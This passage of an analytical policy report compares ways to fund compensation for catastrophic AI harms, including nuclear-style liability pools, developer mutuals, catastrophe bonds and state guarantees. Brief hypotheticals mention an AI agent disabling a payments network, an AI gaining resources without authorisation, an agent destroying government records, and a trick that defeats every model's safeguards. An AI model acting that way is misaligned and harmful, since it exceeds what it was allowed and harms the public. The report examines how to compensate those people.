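The first layer is ordinary compulsory insurance. It covers a whole site, however many reactors are there, and the average premium was about $1.5 million per site in 2025. The second layer costs owners nothing until an accident causes more than $500 million in damage. Each owner then owes up to $158 million for every reactor it has, wherever the accident happened. According to the statute's text on OpenJurist, collection can begin once liability "appears likely to exceed" the first layer, so victims don't have to wait for every lawsuit to end.

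They might still wait a long time. The yearly limit stops one company's accident from ruining the others, but it also limits the pool to collecting $2.3 billion a year, so it takes nearly seven years to pay in full.

The total of about $16.3 billion is also the most that victims can claim. Congress would have to approve any further payment, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and CSIS therefore overstate what victims can rely on when they describe the government as backing the first two layers. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident, because each reactor would count as a separate incident.

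The scheme worked well in its largest test. By the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area around Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers had money available for evacuees' living expenses. The insurers spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, about half of the cover they then provided. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay for a competitor's disaster.

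Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the second layer. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would therefore not contribute, even though it would generate 462 megawatts in total. An AI scheme with a threshold for computing power could similarly exempt a small developer whose model could still do great harm.

### Trout's version for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or could easily have caused, catastrophic losses. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat, or whether the event affected critical infrastructure. Developers would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for these events, and would have to insure it.

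Even under strict liability, a developer could defend itself by showing that the claimant had wrongfully caused the loss or failed to limit it. Under exclusive liability, victims could claim only from the developer. In the payments network example, the customer whose agent caused the outage would owe them nothing. Insurers would then not have to hold money against the same accident under several companies' policies. But victims would lose the customer as a second source of payment, which the AI LEAD Act would give them if the developer were insolvent. The developer's own ability to pay would therefore matter much more.

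Trout would limit liability mainly to keep insurance affordable. A developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, could still leave victims better off. Trout expects raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity but not take more care. That is plausible for a startup that would go bankrupt from a much smaller claim, but a company as rich as Alphabet might take more care if its liability were unlimited.

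A cap of $200 billion would not reduce any claim in the illustrative example, but even with a $20 billion policy, victims would collect only $22 billion after the largest harm. The nuclear scheme avoids this gap by setting the cap at the amount that insurers and reactor owners must provide. Trout would fill the gap with government reinsurance or a government promise to pay.

### A mutual insurer owned by developers

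*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that frontier AI companies would own together. Because its members' money would be at stake, the insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and fund shared safety research.

In a mutual insurer, members pay premiums into a common fund, which pays claims. If the fund runs short, the insurer can usually demand more from its members. Suppose five developers each paid $1 billion a year. After four years without claims, the fund would hold about $20 billion. But if a $20 billion harm occurred at the end of the first year, the members would have to find another $15 billion just as investors were losing confidence in AI.

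*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also recommends an industry mutual. According to CSIS, its 37 co-authors include people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The co-authors expect commercial insurers to contribute expertise but not most of the money.

Their main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American power companies. Its members must belong to the institute that inspects nuclear plants. Trout describes how the institute once got a power company's chief executive removed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings the company had ignored.

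This is good evidence that competitors can supervise one another, but weaker evidence that they will pay strangers harmed by one of them, because the mutual mainly insures its members' own property. For example, it is the only provider of the $1.06 billion of cover each site must have for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The Price-Anderson scheme covers claims from the public.

### Making other developers pay the shortfall

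Under Friedman's proposal, if one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other developers would owe the rest. Unlike members of a mutual, they would owe this without having agreed to insure that developer. Friedman modeled the proposal on the guaranty funds of American states. When an insurer fails, the fund collects money from other insurers in the state to pay the failed insurer's customers.

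Each developer's share of a shortfall would depend on its risk. Friedman suggests that a formula could estimate this from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If four developers had risk scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they would pay $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion, $2.4 billion and $1.2 billion of a $12 billion shortfall. But all three inputs measure size, so a developer that halved its risk through better testing would get no discount unless the formula also measured care.

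Under Friedman's simplest trigger, exhaustion, the other developers pay only after the responsible one has paid all it can. The responsible developer's owners have as much to lose as they would without the scheme, so it does not make them less careful. However, establishing what the developer can pay could take years of bankruptcy proceedings.

The law could instead make the other developers contribute once a judgment passed a fixed sum, or when a public authority decided they should. This could keep the responsible developer in business, which Friedman thinks might be worthwhile if, for example, it was close to a major safety breakthrough. But almost any failing AI developer could claim to be close to one, and a rescue would protect its owners from some of their losses. Friedman suggests making the payments a loan to the developer.

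State guaranty funds can collect from hundreds of insurers, most of which have little to do with the failed company's mistakes. A scheme for frontier AI would have only a few contributors, all selling similar products to the same worried public.

### Catastrophe bonds

An AI catastrophe bond would raise money from investors before any accident. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that a developer set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold investors' money in safe assets that are easy to sell. The developer pays investors a yearly return, known as a coupon. Investors get their money back when the bond ends, unless an event specified in the bond occurs, in which case some or all of the money pays for the damage.

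The coupon would partly depend on an independent index of each developer's safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less. Reti and Weil suggest three triggers:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | The payment closely matches the developer's liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining resources without authorisation | Fast payment | It may not match the harm |
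| Total AI losses across the industry | No dispute over which developer was responsible | A careful developer's bond may pay for a careless one's accident |

In the payments network example, a bond that paid only if an AI gained unauthorised resources might pay nothing, because the AI could disable the network without gaining any. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could move money into escrow, to be paid out once a court confirmed the developer was liable. This would protect the money, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

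The bond should also pay into a trust for victims, to keep the money away from a bankrupt developer's other creditors.

Reti and Weil estimate that investors would want 10 to 14 percent a year if they expected to lose 2 percent of their money a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million, the industry could raise $350 million to $500 million at first. It might raise $3 billion to $5 billion within a few years.

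In the illustrative example, a $500 million bond that paid out after either of the larger harms would raise the promise's value from 27 to 28 percent of expected loss. A $5 billion bond would raise it to 39 percent. Investors would have a 1 percent chance of losing their money each year and, by Reti and Weil's formula, would want a coupon of 5 to 7 percent. The developer would pay $250 million to $350 million a year for cover that added only $50 million to victims' expected compensation.

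### When one accident weakens every payer

The great advantage of a catastrophe bond is that the money is set aside before the disaster. A developer in a pool may have lost its own customers and investors by the time it has to pay. The pool therefore has the same wrong-way risk as a single developer's promise, but across the whole industry.

Suppose four other developers each owe up to $10 billion towards whatever the illustrative developer can't pay. After the $20 billion harm, the developer pays $8 billion and the others pay $3 billion each, so victims receive everything they are owed. After the $200 billion harm, the developer pays $2 billion. The others can raise only $5 billion each, half of what they promised, so victims receive $22 billion.

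The pool pays 58 percent of expected loss, about the same as a $20 billion policy from an outside insurer. The developer could have both. The policy would cover the whole of the middle harm, and after the largest one, victims would receive $42 billion:

| What the other four developers pay after the largest harm | Pool alone | Pool and $20 billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 58% |
| Half of what they owe | 58% | 62% |
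| Everything they owe | 62% | 67% |

Correlation matters less here than it might seem, because the pool is most useful after the $20 billion harm, when the other developers have to pay only 30 percent of what they promised. After the largest harm, $138 billion would remain unpaid even if every source paid in full.

The pool would do much worse if several members owed compensation to their own victims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists ways this could happen, such as a trick that defeats the safeguards of every major model, or a flaw in software that nearly all agents use to connect with other programs. A court ruling could also expand every developer's liability at once. If two of the four faced such claims and could contribute nothing, the other two would have to pay $6 billion each after the $20 billion harm. That is still less than they promised, but their own businesses would be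 in trouble when they had to pay it.

Banks could guarantee the developers' contributions through letters of credit. At the 2 percent fee assumed earlier, guaranteeing all $40 billion would cost $800 million a year. The guarantee would add $20 billion to the payment after the largest harm, but that harm is so rare that the added payment averages only $20 million a year. The other developers might reasonably prefer a guarantee of only the first $3 billion of each contribution, which would be enough to pay for the middle harm.

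An outside insurer's money is safer than a rival developer's, but a crash in AI shares could still reduce it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that even insurers that cover no AI risks would lose money on their investments.

Catastrophe bonds largely avoid the problem if the money is in short-term government debt. In 2008, four bonds with weaker collateral got into difficulty when Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the value of their assets, failed. AI bonds can also be harder to sell because an AI disaster would probably hurt investors' technology shares at the same time as their bonds, whereas natural disasters have little connection with the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. A bond that has paid for one accident also has nothing left for the next, and replacing it could be very expensive.

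### Antitrust law and free riding

Competitors who share losses have good reasons to agree on safety rules, but antitrust law limits such agreements. American courts judge many of them under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test. Sharing a method for stopping agents from using leaked passwords is an easy case, but agreeing to delay every new model by six months would be much riskier, because customers would lose six months of competition. Friedman suggests that Congress could remove the doubt with an explicit exemption.

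American insurers already have a partial exemption from antitrust law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act allows them to pool claims data, and says they often don't because they compete with each other. The Act does not permit boycotts, however. If the law required insurance and the developers' mutual was the only company selling it, the mutual's members could shut out a new developer by refusing to cover it. A regulator would have to let rejected developers appeal, and check that the safety standards weren't merely an obstacle to competition.

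Developers that share losses may still not pay for prevention. In the illustrative pool, the other four developers can expect to pay a total of $128 million a year, or $32 million each. Suppose that inspecting the fifth developer would cost $30 million a year and halve the chance of each harm. The four would save $64 million in total, but each would save only $16 million, so none would pay for the inspections by itself, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A mutual can solve this by charging all its members for inspections, which is one reason to prefer it to residual liability without a shared organisation.

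Developers outside the scheme can still free ride. A foreign company that publishes an open model benefits if the pool's research makes AI safer and its compensation keeps the public calm, but it pays for neither. A legislature could require contributions from any company that sold AI services in its country, but it would find it much harder to collect from one that only published a model for anyone to download.

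### The state as last insurer

The largest harm accounts for $200 million of the $420 million expected loss, or 48 percent. The pool and the policy together pay 21 percent of that harm, leaving $158 billion uncovered. Only a government could plausibly promise to pay the rest, because it can borrow against future taxes when private investors have stopped lending to AI companies.

| Arrangement | Paid after $20 billion of harm | Paid after $200 billion of harm | Share of expected loss |
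|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured promise | $8 billion | $2 billion | 27% |
| $5 billion catastrophe bond | $13 billion | $7 billion | 39% |
| Pool of four other developers | $20 billion | $22 billion | 58% |
| Pool and $20 billion policy | $20 billion | $42 billion | 62% |
| Pool, policy and state guarantee | $20 billion | $200 billion | 100% |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that governments can't convincingly rule out helping after a disaster, so taxpayers already bear some of this risk without being paid for it. A government that promises help in advance can ask for something in return, such as security measures, access to information or a yearly fee. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American government at first promised to pay up to $500 million above the private insurance, and charged reactor owners for the promise. Congress began replacing most of that promise with the owners'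 pool in 1975. The Act has earned the government slightly more than it has cost.

A fair fee for the $158 billion guarantee would be 0.1 percent of it, or $158 million a year. If the chance of the largest harm were 1 percent, the fair fee would be ten times as high. In an earlier paper on uninsurable AI risks, Trout proposed setting such fees by surveying experts, including the developers themselves, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fee can give developers a reason to take care, but it cannot build up a useful fund, because collecting $158 billion at $158 million a year would take a thousand years. Taxpayers would have to provide most of the money after a disaster.

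American terrorism insurance shows how a guarantee can work without an advance fee. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some building projects halted because lenders required the cover. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and has the government share the largest losses. Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer first pays claims equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines of business, and the government then pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $3 billion of terrorism claims would pay $760 million, and the government would pay $2.24 billion.

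If total insured losses stay below a threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it spends through surcharges on later commercial insurance. Other businesses would therefore pay after a moderate attack, while taxpayers would bear more of the cost of a very large one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made insured companies less careful. Britain's equivalent, Pool Re, collects premiums from insurers and pays the government for its guarantee.

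Each year, the US Treasury also makes insurers estimate what a hypothetical attack would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. For an earlier scenario involving nuclear plants, insurers estimated losses of more than $240 billion. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. This would be cheap, since the Treasury's programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The exercise would help a government decide how large a guarantee to offer, but a fair fee also depends on how likely the disaster is, which the Treasury does not ask insurers to estimate.

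CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a guarantee for AI in stages, with government money available only after the industry's own. Its version has about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion pool could pay for all of the middle harm, but the government would still bear almost nine tenths of the largest one.

The law would also have to define which disasters count. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drugmaker Merck and its insurers disputed whether a policy exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. They did not settle until January 2024. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify in advance the type of AI failure, the minimum loss and the official who decides whether both conditions are met.

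### How a guarantee can weaken care

A guarantee that pays only after a developer's owners have lost everything does not make them less careful, and neither does a rescue that wipes out shareholders. Owners are more likely to take less care when the guarantee comes with a cap on liability, as Trout proposes.

If the law limited each developer's liability to $42 billion and the government paid for any harm above that, a startup with $2 billion would still lose everything in a disaster that exceeded the limit. But Alphabet, which could probably pay $200 billion over several years, would save $158 billion if the harm reached $200 billion or more. The government could avoid giving this money to shareholders by paying victims first and then recovering as much as it could from the developer.

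A state guarantee may also make developers' customers and insurers less careful. A hospital that knows the government will pay injured patients has less reason to choose a developer with good insurance. Insurers may spend less on inspections if most of a large loss will fall on the government. Customers and insurers should therefore both bear part of the loss before the guarantee applies.

CSIS argues that its proposed guarantee would cost nothing if private insurers cover AI well, because it would never pay out. The government would indeed spend no cash, but an unused guarantee can still encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and taxpayers bear those risks even in years without an accident.

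### When the state is the victim

A government that guarantees its own losses doesn't transfer the risk to anyone else. If an AI agent destroyed Australia's Medicare records and the Australian government had promised to cover the damage, taxpayers would pay for the repairs, just as they would have without the promise. Any fees the government had collected from developers would cover part of the cost, but the rest of the money would only move from one public account to another.

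Suppose a fifth of the $200 billion harm is damage to the government's own systems and the cost of its emergency services. If everyone shares the $42 billion from private sources in proportion to their losses, the government's part of the $158 billion shortfall is $31.6 billion. Its guarantee moves the other $126.4 billion of losses from victims to taxpayers. Excluding the money the government would pay itself, the combined arrangements cover about 92 percent of expected loss instead of 100 percent.

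A guarantee from another government would be different. American federal money could pay for damage to a city's computers, and could also compensate Australia if Congress chose to cover foreign victims. Nuclear law gives little reason to expect generosity. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an international agreement adds only about $57 million to the money available after an American accident.

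A government can also buy protection against its own losses from private investors. Jamaica collected $150 million from a catastrophe bond after Hurricane Melissa in 2025, which covered only a small part of the damage. With a similar bond for AI accidents, a government could get cash for repairs without first winning a lawsuit against the developer.
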